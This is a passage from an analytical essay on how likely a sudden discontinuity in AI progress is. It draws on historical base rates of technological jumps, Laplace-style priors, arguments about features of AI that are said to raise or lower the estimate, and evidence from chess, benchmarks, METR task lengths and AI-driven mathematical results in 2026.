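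The speedruns also provide a loose check on the 50 percent figure. Each of the 25 categories in the sample had at least 50 records, so at a 1.4 percent chance per record, about half of them would have had a jump. Erdil and Sevilla noticed a sudden switch to faster progress in only a few. Such a switch differs slightly from a jump, but the shortfall still suggests that the rate per record does not apply to an activity where records are set so often.

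### What counts as one opportunity

A forecaster can count opportunities for a jump in years, in records or in amounts of research. The most thorough work on this choice, Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), is about the arrival of AGI rather than a sudden jump. It treats AI research as a series of trials, each with the same unknown chance of producing AGI.

The classic way to estimate such a chance is Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the next trial a probability of success of 1 ÷ (n + 2) after n failures and no successes. With one trial a year from 1956 to 2020, the rule gives AGI a 1 in 66 chance in the following year and a 20 percent chance by 2036. It also implies that someone in 1956 should have put the probability of AGI within ten years at 91 percent. That figure should not depend on how the ten years are divided into trials, but it falls to 83 percent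 with two-year trials and rises to 99 percent with one-month trials.

Davidson avoids this by estimating the chance of success over a long period, based on how comparable research efforts have fared, and then dividing that chance among the trials. If the trials are shorter, each gets a smaller chance and the total stays the same. This also resolves the puzzle of the fifty records, because a forecaster who gives a jump a 1 percent chance in ten years should give each of the fifty records in that decade a chance of about 0.02 percent.

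If the first trial has a chance of 1 in N, the chance on the next trial after n failures is, on Davidson's preferred setting,

1 ÷ (N + n)

His central choice was N = 300, with each trial lasting one year. After 64 failures, the chance of success in the next trial was 1 in 364, which gives a cumulative chance of about 4 percent by 2036.

Counting trials by research effort instead of years can change the estimate, unlike switching from years to months, because effort can grow unusually fast. In a second version, Davidson counted each 1 percent increase in the total years researchers had spent on AI as a trial. He took the average growth of American research, 4.3 percent a year, as normal. The number of AI papers had grown by about 11 percent a year, which gave AI roughly two and a half times as many trials per year as a typical field. In a third version, a trial was a 1 percent increase in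 the computation used for the largest AI system.

| One trial | Chance of AGI by 2036, central estimate |
|---|---|
| A calendar year | 4% |
| 1% more total research | 8% |
| 1% more computation in the largest system | 15% |

The last figure is high partly because Davidson gave half the weight to a version in which the trials begin only once computation comparable to a human brain's became affordable. By design, all three figures leave out evidence about how close AI already is to AGI.

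None of these percentages is the probability of a jump, since AGI could arrive in small steps and a jump could happen in a system far short of AGI. But the same reasoning about exposure applies to jumps. If jumps depend on research effort rather than on time, and AI effort grows two and a half times as fast as usual, then an annual chance of 0.1 percent becomes 0.25 percent, and the chance over ten years rises from about 1 to 2.5 percent.

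Davidson also considered starting the trials in 5000 BC, with each year weighted by population, economic growth or technological progress. On those weights, the nearly 7,000 years before 1956 amount to only 139 to 220 modern years. The pooled rate, the lowest in the ten-year comparison, weights all years equally, so its 0.2 percent per decade is probably too low for a modern technology.

In Davidson's formula, 70 years without a jump reduce a chance of 1 in 1,000 only to 1 in 1,070, whereas the two-stage model cut the same starting chance in half. This is because the two-stage model attributes the whole risk to a hazard of 1 percent, which would more likely than not have produced a jump by now. Davidson's formula spreads most of the risk over much smaller hazards, which make 70 years without a jump unsurprising.

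A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of the method, objects that there is no clear "first trial" and no sensible way to give it a probability. The starting date matters little. With a first-trial probability of 1 in 300, moving the start from 1956 to 1945 changes the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2 to 4.1 percent, and moving it to 2000 changes the chance to 4.8 percent. The objection is stronger against the choice of first-trial probability, since 1 in 1,000 gives 1.5 percent and 1 in 100 gives 8.9 percent. For jumps, we can estimate this probability from the historical count.

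Without such a count the estimate would be far higher. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, derive a form of the rule that gives the same answer however one divides the time. After T years without an event, the chance of at least one in the next t years is

t ÷ (T + t)

For a field that has gone 70 years without a large jump, this rule gives a probability of 10 ÷ 80, or 12.5 percent, that one will happen in the next ten years. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule overestimates the probability when there is good reason to expect a long wait. The history of other technologies provides such a reason and lowers the estimate to about 1 percent.

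They also point out that an event carries no information about frequency if the choice of data guaranteed it. Someone who begins a list of pandemics with the first known pandemic should leave that one out when estimating the rate. The same applies to a famous leap that prompted people to suggest a trend. In the extreme case, if the researchers had chosen each of the 12 trends with large robust jumps because of a jump they already knew about, only 2 of the 14 jumps would be evidence about frequency. The actual problem is less severe because the team came across many discontinuities unexpectedly.

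### Small samples

The range of rates compatible with a share p in n cases is roughly

p ± 2 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

For 12 trends in 38, the approximate range is 17 to 47 percent. The approximation is poor for very small counts. An exact calculation for 4 technologies in 50 gives 2 to 19 percent. Both ranges are too narrow, because the 38 trends are not independent and the 4 is an assumption rather than a count.

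The choice of unit affects the yearly rates more than chance does. Fourteen events are compatible with a pooled rate between about 0.01 and 0.03 percent a year, a factor of three, while the ten-year estimates in the comparison differ by a factor of 250.

### One metric or any metric

So far the calculation has been for one metric, chosen in advance. The chance that at least one of m independent metrics jumps is much higher:

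chance of a jump somewhere = 1 − (1 − p)^m

If each metric has a 1 percent chance of a sudden jump in ten years, and the metrics are independent, the chance of at least one jump is 18 percent for 20 metrics and 63 percent for 100. Real metrics overlap, so the effective number of independent metrics is smaller. AI Impacts lists eight possible measures for the cotton gin alone, including cotton ginned per worker per day, injuries to workers and the value of cotton, and one good machine might improve several at once. Even so, someone who looks through hundreds of AI benchmarks after the fact should expect to find a jump.

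In the discussion of Sempere's estimate, a reader argued that this wider search is right because a leap in any strategically important ability would matter. The reader's example was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. It seemed to follow the existing trend on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but it could still have been a leap in reasoning or in writing code, though the reader doubted that it was. The argument is sound if the forecaster lists the important abilities beforehand, because otherwise almost any surprising result could be added later.

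A sudden jump in one component causes a smaller jump in a broad measure, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* also argues. If an index averages 100 tests that normally improve at the same steady rate, and one test suddenly gains 100 years of progress, the index gains only one year.

The rate also depends on the kind of metric. AI Impacts found large discontinuities in 11 of the 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, but in none of the six that tracked how well a product served its main purpose. This may be evidence that broad measures of AI will progress smoothly, but zero in six is compatible with a true rate as high as 46 percent.

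### A hundred years of progress in a fast field

The threshold for a large jump, 100 years of progress at once, is poorly suited to a field whose metrics double within months. A metric that doubles every d years would have to grow by a factor of 2^(100 ÷ d) to reach it.

| Doubling time | Gain worth 10 years | Gain worth 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 500 years (explosives before 1945) | 1.4% | 15% |
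| 43 years (European books after the printing press) | 17% | 5-fold |
| 1 year | 1,000-fold | 10^30-fold |
| 3.5 months | 20-billion-fold | 10^103-fold |

An explosive 15 percent better than its predecessors would have been a century ahead of its time, but no physically possible advance could be a century ahead in a field that doubles every 3.5 months.

A commenter on Sempere's estimate considered a hypothetical case in which the United States had secretly run an AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project for five years and finished it the next day. The commenter put its cost at about $1 trillion, 10,000 times the roughly $100 million cost of the largest projects of the time. That is about 13 doublings. At the pace at which computation in the largest AI systems was then growing, the project would have been a discontinuity of slightly under four years, well short of even a moderate one.

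For fast metrics, then, a rate of 0.1 percent a year is probably too high for jumps of a hundred years, and it does not cover the jumps of two to four years that could matter in practice. The historical count cannot give a rate for these smaller jumps because it did not include them. Of the 20 robust discontinuities of at least ten years, 14 were over a hundred, so lowering the threshold tenfold raised the count by less than half. If this pattern continued, two-year jumps would be only slightly more common than ten-year ones, but most historical trends could not have shown a two-year jump because they set a new record only every 14 years or so.

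## Features of AI said to raise or lower the estimate

The historical rate of about 1 percent a decade applies to a technology the forecaster knows nothing specific about. Several features of AI seem relevant to a jump. Programs are easy to copy, intelligence may be simpler than it looks, and thousands of researchers are already working on AI. But many earlier technologies had similar features, and the historical count already includes any jumps those features caused. A feature of AI should therefore change the estimate only if it is uncommon among other technologies and those that have it jump unusually often or unusually rarely.

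Suppose that 10 of 100 past technologies had a large jump. If all 100 were expensive to design, then learning that AI is expensive to design leaves its chance at 10 percent. If only 20 of them used electricity, and 2 of those 20 jumped, the chance for an electrical technology is still 10 percent. But if 20 of them replaced human labour, and 6 of those jumped, the chance for a technology that replaces human labour is 30 percent. In general,

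chance of a jump given the feature = base rate × (share of jumping technologies with the feature ÷ share of all technologies with it)

The share of discontinuous technologies that have a given feature cannot exceed 100 percent, so a feature that half of all technologies have can at most double the estimate, and one that 90 percent have can raise it by at most a ninth.

In 2018 AI Impacts reviewed the arguments that AI is special and answered most of them with some version of this rule. At the time it had verified only about five discontinuities of more than ten years, and by 2020 it had found 88. The higher count raises the starting estimate for every technology, but it is not a reason to treat AI differently. The review also covers human evolution and AI that improves itself, which raise further issues.

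### A single discovery

If a technology is simple, researchers may find it in a few steps or even in one. If it is also valuable, each step should be a huge advance on some metric people care about. AI Impacts gives some reasons why intelligence might be like this. The mental moves needed to play Go may be nearly all that a large class of intellectual work requires. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks that underlies current AI, may already be the general recipe for intelligence and need only hardware and some adjustment.

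That last possibility is a weak reason to expect a jump. If researchers already have the algorithm, they mainly need to accumulate computing power, which normally happens gradually. A leap in understanding requires a discovery that nobody has made yet.

AI Impacts replies that discontinuities have been rare even though people have invented many simple things. The group knew of no strong reason to think that intelligence is simpler than all those inventions. It would find the argument compelling if such a reason emerged and if very simple inventions turned out to cause discontinuities that its search had missed. The published count doesn't sort technologies by simplicity, so it can't show whether the second condition holds.

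*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project that maps the assumptions behind debates about AI risk, ties the likelihood of a jump to the number of breakthroughs that remain. If only a few remain, the last one might take AI from far below human level to human level, whereas the last of a hundred would slightly improve a system that was already almost as useful. The project suggests defining "few" by comparison with the past. It counts three major paradigms in AI so far (hand-coded knowledge, deep search and deep learning) and perhaps thirty smaller breakthroughs, such as the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. "Few" would then mean no more than two new paradigms and nine smaller breakthroughs.

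Even a short list of breakthroughs does not imply a large discontinuity. Thirty breakthroughs since 1956 come to about one every two years. If the last one is as big as its predecessors, it will amount to about two years of progress, well short of even a moderate discontinuity. To equal a century of progress, it would have to be more than forty times as big as a typical breakthrough.

The last step might be that big if it supplied what the project calls "missing gears", parts without which the rest of the system does very little. The project's example is whole brain emulation, a detailed computer simulation of a human brain. A simulation that is 99 percent finished presumably has far less than 99 percent of a brain's abilities. Deep learning seems less prone to this problem, because systems well short of AGI are already useful.

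Advanced AI may also need no further breakthroughs, only more computing power. A jump would then happen only if a system with slightly too little computing power were much less capable than one with just enough. The project treats this as an open question whose answer may depend on the type of AI.

### Cheap copies

The first AGI may be very expensive to develop, but a second copy will cost little more than the hardware it runs on. A huge number of copies could exist soon after the first system, which would look like a discontinuity in the total amount of intelligence outside human brains.

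AI Impacts answers that nearly every product costs a lot to design and much less to reproduce, and software doesn't even need a factory. If this caused discontinuities, they would be everywhere. They aren't, because a new product normally replaces one that is only slightly worse and already exists in many copies. The group gives the example of an audio player installed on a million computers. If a new player is 5 percent better, installing it on all of them improves the total by 5 percent, and even that happens slowly because people feel little urgency to replace a player that works.

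The explanation is more persuasive than the appeal to history. Software is typically nearly free to copy, but only two of the 21 areas in the historical count are software: chess programs and image recognition. Neither had a discontinuity of ten years, though two cases are little evidence.

The explanation depends on there being a slightly worse predecessor. AI Impacts accepts that if someone had produced human-level AGI in 2018, it would have been far better than anything computers were then doing and might have spread quickly. But that system would already have been a discontinuity before anyone copied it, so it is hard to see how copying could cause a jump, though it can make one larger.

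A related argument is that finding a workable design probably takes more computation than training one system, and training takes much more than running it. A developer with enough hardware to find the design could therefore run vast numbers of copies as soon as training ended. AI Impacts gives the same reply, though it thinks there may be a stronger form of the argument that it has not understood. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* describes one possible form, a "hardware overhang", in which developers have enough spare hardware to quickly duplicate the first human-level system, speed it up or enlarge it. This is most likely if the last obstacle is a missing idea, since hardware can accumulate while researchers look for it. If the last obstacle is hardware, developers will have little to spare.

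Improvements to systems already in use could also spread quickly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* says someone outside an AI company could find a better way to draw out the abilities of its models. It warns that if the method needs only ordinary customer access, many users could suddenly have capabilities that nobody has tested for safety. The size of the jump would still depend on how good the method was.

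### Starting high

A new technology can start high on a metric that had no earlier history. The first aeroplane did not go very far or very fast, but it was 40 feet wide, and inventors did not have to start with a microscopic flying machine and work up to that width. AGI might similarly start high on a metric that matters.

The historical base rate can't be used to estimate how likely AGI is to start high, because AI Impacts left first moves out of its count. The group lists several reasons why AGI might be especially likely to do so. It would be unusually novel, so it might begin progress on metrics that nobody has needed before. Mature AGI would be enormously valuable, so perhaps the most basic working version would be too. AGI may also have no useful half-finished form, much like a word processor.

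AI Impacts mainly replies that if the new metric were important, some broader and older measure would jump too. It also saw no sign that technologies of great eventual importance begin with larger leaps. Of the discontinuities it knew of in 2018, nuclear weapons were arguably very important, but high-temperature superconductors, rocket cars and slightly faster aeroplanes were not. Humans are also evidence that a general intelligence can work while being far from ideal. AI Impacts would take the argument more seriously if someone found an important technology that started high on a new metric while every broader measure stayed on trend, or if historical data showed that valuable technologies tend to start high.

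The aeroplane supports the reply, but its effect was delayed. The Wright brothers' flights in 1903 did not affect the broader measure, the speed of crossing the Atlantic. That speed jumped centuries ahead of its trend in 1919 with the first non-stop flight, after sixteen years of improvement had made aeroplanes good enough to compete with ships.

### Uneven skills

To replace a person at a task, a machine must be good enough at every part of it. By the time its weakest skill is good enough, it may be far better than a person at other parts. AI Impacts gives the example of self-driving cars, which may be much better than human drivers at noticing bicycles by the time they are safe enough for all conditions. Bicycle safety could then improve abruptly as the cars become common. Similarly, the first AI that can do most human work might do parts of it superhumanly well.

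The group thinks two points answer this argument. First, if the argument were right, a large discontinuity should occur whenever one type of process replaces another. Such replacements are not very rare, but large discontinuities are. Second, people can adopt a machine's strengths before it is ready to replace them. Drivers already use computers to navigate, for example, so self-driving cars will not cause a sudden improvement in navigation. The group admits that this second point has limits, since a human driver cannot use the fast reactions of a computer that cannot drive safely.

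The first reply may be too hasty, because replacement could make jumps more likely even if they remained rare. At least four of the ten events behind the large robust discontinuities involved a new type of process: telegraph cables overtook ships, aeroplanes overtook ships, missiles overtook aeroplanes, and nuclear weapons overtook chemical explosives. The first transatlantic cable is a particularly clear example of uneven performance across tasks. It was vastly faster than ships for short messages but useless for long ones, and merchants could not use it to make a ship faster.

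New technologies have also replaced old ones without a discontinuity of ten years. Telecommunications went from the telegraph to optical fibre without one, and deaths from syphilis showed none when penicillin replaced an older drug. To adjust for replacement, a forecaster would need to know how often it happened in trends without jumps, which the published count doesn't include. Replacement is a plausible reason to raise the estimate, but by an unknown amount.

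### Thresholds in value

Gradual technical progress could cause a sudden change in something people care about more directly, such as economic value or the ability to seize power. Boats, for example, may improve steadily for centuries, but the next island becomes reachable as soon as one boat is good enough to make the crossing.

AI Impacts argues that value should grow more smoothly than technical performance. Suppose that guns fire bullets at 100 metres per second, and that a gun reaching just over 500 would be a hundred times as useful, while other increases in speed would help only slightly. Buyers would pay up to a hundred times as much for the faster gun, so manufacturers would start making it even if it cost nearly a hundred times as much to produce. Bullet speed would jump from 100 to just over 500, but usefulness per dollar would hardly change at first. It would then rise gradually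 as production became cheaper.

Nuclear weapons may fit this pattern, since their power per kilogram jumped, but perhaps not their power per dollar. The group calls the argument theoretical and doesn't know how well the evidence supports it in general. Even if jumps in value were common, the group would find the case for a jump in AI only mildly stronger, because a general tendency is no reason to single out AI.

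The gun argument works only if manufacturers anticipate the threshold and the cost of reaching it falls gradually. If a new trick suddenly let one of them make the faster gun for twice the price of an ordinary one, usefulness per dollar would rise fiftyfold. A threshold in AI could cause a similar jump in value if nobody expected it or if a discovery made it cheap to cross. Smooth growth in usefulness per dollar also offers limited reassurance about safety, because a system can be dangerous while it is still poor value for money.

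Google DeepMind regards thresholds as the most compelling conceptual argument for a jump. For example, reasoning might at some point become coherent enough to unlock many new abilities at once. Something similar has already happened with chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, because it helps only in models above a certain size. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* points out that this is the size at which chain of thought overtakes the usual way of questioning a model, and that its overall performance improves smoothly as models grow. The performance of the better method therefore starts to rise faster at that size but does not jump. The company then applies the base-rate rule, because other fields also have thresholds and discontinuities are rare in them.

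### Competition with humans

The strongest reason to think a threshold would matter more in AI is that humans do most of the world's valuable work. Going from slightly worse than a human to slightly better might cause a sudden jump in value, even if nothing in nature makes human-level intelligence special. Few technologies have overtaken something so widespread and important, so the base rate does not already account for this feature.

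AI Impacts doubts that there is a single threshold at which AI overtakes people. People differ in skill, and a machine's advantage over any one person differs from task to task. If AI overtakes people on 1,000 kinds of task at various times over ten years, it will overtake them on about 100 a year on average, which is fast but not a sudden jump. The group would reconsider if human ability turned out to vary very little on some dimension of thinking that matters for almost every task.

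AI can cross even a wide range of human performance quickly if it is improving fast enough. Employers will have time to adjust if AI takes twenty years to go from the weakest human performance to the strongest, but if it takes two months, they will experience a sudden change even though AI has stayed exactly on its trend. Competition with humans could therefore cause an economic shock without a jump in AI progress.

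### Crowded fields

The main argument for a lower estimate is that so many people are working on AI. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, holds that when a goal is obviously valuable, many people pursue it in many ways and soon find the large, easy gains. The remaining gains are small and take a lot of work. A new approach usually starts out worse than the old one, and in a large field people notice it and invest in it well before it overtakes the old one. Big surprises are more likely in small fields, such as aviation in 1903, which attracted few people partly because the first aeroplanes had little practical use.

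*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, argues that a sudden jump is less likely because billions of dollars and thousands of researchers are devoted to AI each year. It then checks this argument against the historical count of discontinuities, since people were trying to improve those metrics too. This crowding justifies lowering the estimate below the base rate only to the extent that AI is more crowded than the historical fields were. If they were equally crowded, the base rate already reflects crowding, and lowering the estimate further would count it twice.

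AI is very probably a more crowded field than the building of record-breaking towers and ships. There is some evidence in the count that crowding matters. AI Impacts checked three measures of particle accelerators and three of telecommunications, both large professional fields, and found no discontinuity equal to even ten years of previous progress. However, the discontinuities from nuclear weapons and the intercontinental missile came from very well-funded programmes. Spending may smooth progress much less when a single secret project does most of it than when many competing groups share it.

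More researchers also make more attempts, so if jumps depend on effort, the rapid growth of AI research raises the annual chance of one by a factor of about two and a half, on Davidson's figures. Crowding lowers the chance by making each advance smaller. A forecaster who adjusts for the extra attempts should also adjust for the smaller steps, but the historical count doesn't separate the two effects.

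The size of a field also depends on where its boundaries are drawn, which is partly a matter of choice. Heavier-than-air flight was a small field in 1903, but flight as a whole, which included balloons and airships, was much larger. AI as a whole is extremely crowded today, though an unfashionable approach to it may not be.

### Many streams of research

Google DeepMind adds that researchers in a large field divide the problem into many smaller ones, and a leap on one of these often has little effect on the whole. Researchers also tend to take the easiest gains first, so leaps become harder to find even within a subproblem.

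If the subproblems are substitutes, meaning that progress on one can stand in for progress on another, overall progress is a sum of many contributions and their ups and downs partly cancel. Suppose there are k streams of research, each with the same standard deviation σ in its yearly progress, and that the correlation between any two of them is ρ. Then

standard deviation of average progress = σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ k)

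Progress averaged over 100 independent streams is ten times as steady as progress in a single stream. If the streams have a pairwise correlation of 0.2, it is only about twice as steady, and adding more streams barely helps. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* assumes only that the streams are at least partly independent, so the benefit could be anywhere from modest to large.

The contributions of substitutes do not always add together, however, because sometimes people use only the best one. Ships and telegraph cables could both carry a short message across the Atlantic, but the record speed depended only on the faster of the two, so it rose by the cable's full advantage over ships. Rival designs for AGI might be substitutes in this sense.

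If the subproblems are complements, meaning that a system needs all of them solved, the unsolved ones become bottlenecks. In a job with ten one-hour stages, a machine that does one stage instantly only shortens the job from ten hours to nine. But if machines already do nine stages almost instantly and a person needs an hour for the tenth, automating that last stage cuts the job from an hour to almost nothing.

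Complements therefore reduce the effect of most leaps but greatly increase the effect of the one that removes the last bottleneck, which is how missing gears would cause a jump. In a crowded field, researchers will usually notice such a bottleneck and work hard on it, so they may well remove it gradually. The risk of a jump is greatest if partial solutions to the bottleneck don't work.

Google DeepMind allows for two exceptions. One is a change of paradigm, which could create new subproblems and a very different rate of progress, and would require the company to fundamentally reconsider its safety plan. It thinks such a change is unlikely because the current paradigm has a large lead in expertise and investment, continued success reduces the incentive to fund alternatives, and no mature alternative looks equally promising. Christiano's argument makes these reasons less reassuring. A lack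 of funding makes a discovery less likely in any given year, but it also leaves the alternatives uncrowded, and large gains that need little investment tend to remain in uncrowded fields.

The other exception is a radically different way of training models within the current paradigm. Such a technique would probably follow its own scaling law, the regular relationship between training computation and model performance. Transformers, for example, scale differently from LSTMs, an older type of neural network for processing text. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* considers it unlikely that a new technique will start far above the best existing one, but does not rule it out. A better training method could also improve most skills at once, in which case averaging over many skills would not smooth out the jump.

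### The type of metric

Some kinds of metric have jumped far more often than others. AI Impacts calls a metric a feature if it measures something desirable that is far from a technology's whole purpose, such as the size of a ship. A performance metric comes close to measuring the whole purpose, and a value metric also accounts for costs and other considerations. Separately, AI Impacts distinguishes metrics of usable products from those of basic technical parameters, whole industries and society.

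| Type of metric | Example | Trends | With a discontinuity of ten years or more | With a large discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product feature | Size of ships | 16 | 13 (81%) | 11 (69%) |
| Technical feature | Light intensity | 8 | 4 (50%) | 3 (38%) |
| Product performance | Cotton ginned per person per day | 6 | 2 (33%) | 0 |
| All other types | Total production of books | 8 | 1 (13%) | 1 (13%) |

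The pattern makes sense because it is harder to make a product suddenly much better at its whole purpose than to push a single feature to an extreme. Anyone with enough money can push one feature at the expense of everything else, as the builders of the Great Eastern did.

Six performance trends are very few, but they contrast sharply with product features. None of the six had a large discontinuity, while 11 of the 16 product-feature trends did. If those 11 had been distributed at random among the 22 trends, the chance that none would be a performance trend is 0.6 percent. The same calculation gives 15 percent for the contrast with technical features, which could therefore easily be luck.

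Even the larger contrast is fragile. AI Impacts seems to have left out two doubtful jumps of over a thousand years in cotton ginned per person per day, which is a performance metric. The product features probably include three measures of structure height that all jumped with the same early pyramids. If one counts cotton as having a large discontinuity and treats the three height trends as one, the chance of a result this lopsided rises from 0.6 to 7 percent. Height has also had far more time to jump, since some height records cover more than eleven thousand years, while the cotton data begin in 1720.

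Large robust discontinuities provide a somewhat better comparison. Outside the two feature categories, the only trend with large discontinuities has four, the same number as book production, and Grace did not judge those robust. So all 12 trends with a large robust discontinuity were among the 24 features, and the other 14 trends had none. Zero in 14 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 23 percent.

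Measures of AI exist at every level of this scheme. The computation used to train a model is a technical feature. The score on a single test is more like a product feature, because developers can pursue it at the expense of other skills. The share of paid work that a system can do is close to a performance metric, and the cost of doing that work is close to a value metric. An index that averages many tests falls between feature and performance. A general measure of AI ability therefore seems closer to the types that rarely jump, which is some reason to lower the estimate for an AI jump.

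But developers can increase general ability in AI by spending more money, just as shipbuilders could increase the size of a ship. Spending ten times as much on a ship made it bigger but not necessarily better at its job, while spending ten times as much on training usually makes an AI system better at most things. If one developer suddenly spent far more than anyone had before, general ability might leap ahead of its historical trend, much as ship size did with the Great Eastern, and the rate for product features would be more relevant.

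## What AI's own record of progress adds

AI's own past is the most direct evidence of whether it is prone to jumps. The historical count includes two areas of AI, image recognition and chess. Neither had a discontinuity of ten years, but only chess had a record long enough for a proper test.

### Image recognition and chess

Many researchers date the current period of AI from AlexNet, a neural network that entered the annual ImageNet image-labeling contest in 2012. Every team in 2010 and 2011 got at least 25 percent of the labels wrong, while AlexNet got 16.4 percent wrong. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts the leap at three years of progress when measured by the error rate, four years by its logarithm and six years by its reciprocal.

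These figures are weak evidence about whether AI progress is smooth. AI Impacts requires two earlier points to measure a discontinuity, and the contest had exactly two, so the past trend was the change over a single year. If the best team had improved half as much in that year, the six-year leap would have measured more than ten years. Measured by raw error rate, even a program that made no mistakes would have been only about ten years ahead of the trend.

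Chess has a much longer record. The Swedish Chess Computer Association plays programs against each other on standard hardware and rates them on the Elo scale, on which a given gap in points always means the same chance of winning. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, the best rating rose steadily from 1984 to 2018, except for one notable leap in 2008 equal to four years of progress at the previous rate. A new program, Rybka 3, took the lead just as the association moved some programs to a faster computer. Rating lists that kept their old hardware also jumped, but by less, so both the software and the faster computer contributed.

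The steady trend seems to have continued. *How much has discovery accelerated?*, a 2026 collection of public data on discoveries, includes data on the chess program Stockfish running on fixed hardware. Stockfish gained about 675 points between 2013 and 2026, or around 50 a year, with no sign of acceleration.

### The argument over GPT-3

Sempere gave GPT-3 as a possible reason to expect more jumps in AI than in other technologies. Readers debated this in the comments on *A prior for technological discontinuities*, his essay on the 50 technologies. One pointed out that language models were already known to improve predictably as they grow. OpenAI had built a bigger one to see whether the pattern would hold, and it did. Another replied that the pattern was irrelevant, and that the test was how far GPT-3 had lowered the best existing prediction error and how long its training had taken. The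 pattern cannot rule out a discontinuity in calendar time, because a model can lie exactly on the curve of error against size and still arrive years before anyone expected a model that big.

Figures from the same thread suggest that GPT-3 was only about five months ahead of the trend in model size. It had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. The previous record holder, Microsoft's Turing-NLG, had 17 billion and came out about four months earlier. BERT, a leading model of late 2018, had 340 million, so the largest models had grown about 50-fold in the 16 months before Turing-NLG. At that pace, another tenfold increase would have taken about nine months rather than four. The thread's figures on prediction error showed no obvious break either. Nobody in the discussion produced a series of earlier results that would show a leap in another ability, such as writing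 code.

The readers also disagreed about whether a leap in spending should count as a discontinuity. One argued that if a company gets ahead by spending more to move further along a known curve, the discontinuity is in investment rather than technology, and gave AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as an example. Another answered that several of the historical discontinuities had also come from leaps in investment.

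Whether to count leaps that came from spending depends on what the forecaster wants to predict. AI Impacts counted them, as with the Great Eastern, so anyone who applies its frequency to AI should count them too. They are not evidence against Google DeepMind's assumption, which is about progress relative to inputs. The reader who wanted to separate these leaps from the others also concluded that if some historical jumps came from sudden spending, and AI investment is unlikely to leap, the rate for AI should be lower than the historical one.

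### The size of benchmark improvements

Two famous systems are a small sample. Erdil and Sevilla built a statistical model from hundreds of machine-learning benchmarks, in which the size of the t-th improvement follows

log(size) = α + β × log(t) + noise

Here size is the change in the log odds of an error, α is the benchmark's starting level, and β is about −0.6, so improvements shrink as they accumulate. The noise has a standard deviation of about 1, so 95 percent of improvements should fall between roughly one-seventh and seven times the predicted size.

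Erdil and Sevilla tested the model by holding back the last improvement on each of 254 benchmarks and predicting it from the others. The average error was 10.6 percent, compared with 16.9 percent for a forecast of no improvement. About 2 percent of the predictions were wrong by a factor of more than seven, close to what the noise term implies. They concluded that sudden large improvements are rare but that nobody can rule them out.

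The model's estimate for very large jumps depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the noise. On a benchmark with a new record every ten weeks, a ten-year discontinuity would be about fifty times the average improvement. If the noise follows a bell curve even for jumps that large, the chance of such a jump in a decade is less than one in a thousand. But we can't tell from 1,552 improvements whether it does. For example, a similar curve fitted to chemical explosives would have made nuclear weapons look impossible.

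Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan distinguishes broad benchmarks from single tasks. Scores averaged over many tasks have risen fairly predictably with computation, while performance on one task can stay near zero and then rise steeply. The predictability of the averaged scores favours a low prior probability of a sudden jump in AI, because such a jump is by definition a jump on a broad measure. It is less reassuring about a sudden jump in one dangerous skill.

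### A faster year without a large jump

In 2025 AI companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning and trained several models with far more computation than GPT-4. If AI were prone to jump when its inputs grow, that would have been a good year to see a jump. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who had thought very fast progress was plausible that year, reviewed the results in August in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025).

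Greenblatt relied on a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. That length had historically doubled about every 210 days, but it doubled about every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. Greenblatt therefore estimated that progress was about 50 percent faster than before, with no very large jumps. He noted that the data also fit a single bump when OpenAI released o3, followed by a return to roughly the old rate.

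Even that bump would have been small. From January to mid-August 2025, progress with a doubling time of 135 days equaled about 350 days of progress at the historical rate, which put AI about four months ahead of the old trend. A ten-year discontinuity would have required 17 doublings at once.

Greenblatt expected progress to feel relatively steady for another year or two. In mathematics, it did not.

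### Mathematics in 2026

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often they appear in the titles and abstracts of mathematical papers. In the six months to December 2026, AI systems, or people with heavy AI assistance, resolved 32 of the top 100, more than the total resolved from 1992 to 2025. No earlier year had more than four. On 20 November, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models resolved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem.

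The size of the jump, measured in years of progress, depends on the trend used for comparison. The 34 years from 1992 to 2025 produced fewer than 32 solutions, so at that pace six months of 2026 equaled at least about 34 years of progress. From 1975 to 2025, 54 of the top 100 problems were solved, slightly more than one a year, which makes the jump about 30 years. For the top 300, where 95 problems were solved in six months, it is about 27 years.

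A different record gives a larger figure. Bergal, in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and found that the share still unresolved falls by half about every 117 years. For 32 percent of such a list to be resolved, the normal wait is

117 × log₂(1 ÷ 0.68) ≈ 65 years

| Past trend | Years of progress in six months of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Top 100 problems, 1992 to 2025 | at least 34 |
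| Top 100 problems, 1975 to 2025 | 30 |
| Top 300 problems, 1975 to 2025 | 27 |
| Notable conjectures on Wikipedia | 65 |

Bergal warns that people may be more likely to remember old conjectures that someone solved, and that very hard conjectures may be more notable, so the 65-year estimate is the least reliable of the four. All four fall between 10 and 100 years, which makes the leap moderate on the historical scale. The leap is also robust, unlike AlexNet's, because it is based on fifty years of fairly regular data.

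The leap also doesn't seem to depend on an unusual selection of problems. Binder found that counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results in the top 300, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade, although some mathematicians had speculated that AI was mainly good at finding them. The solution rate rose at least 39-fold in every band of the ranking, from the ten most discussed problems to those ranked 101 to 300.

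### One advance or many

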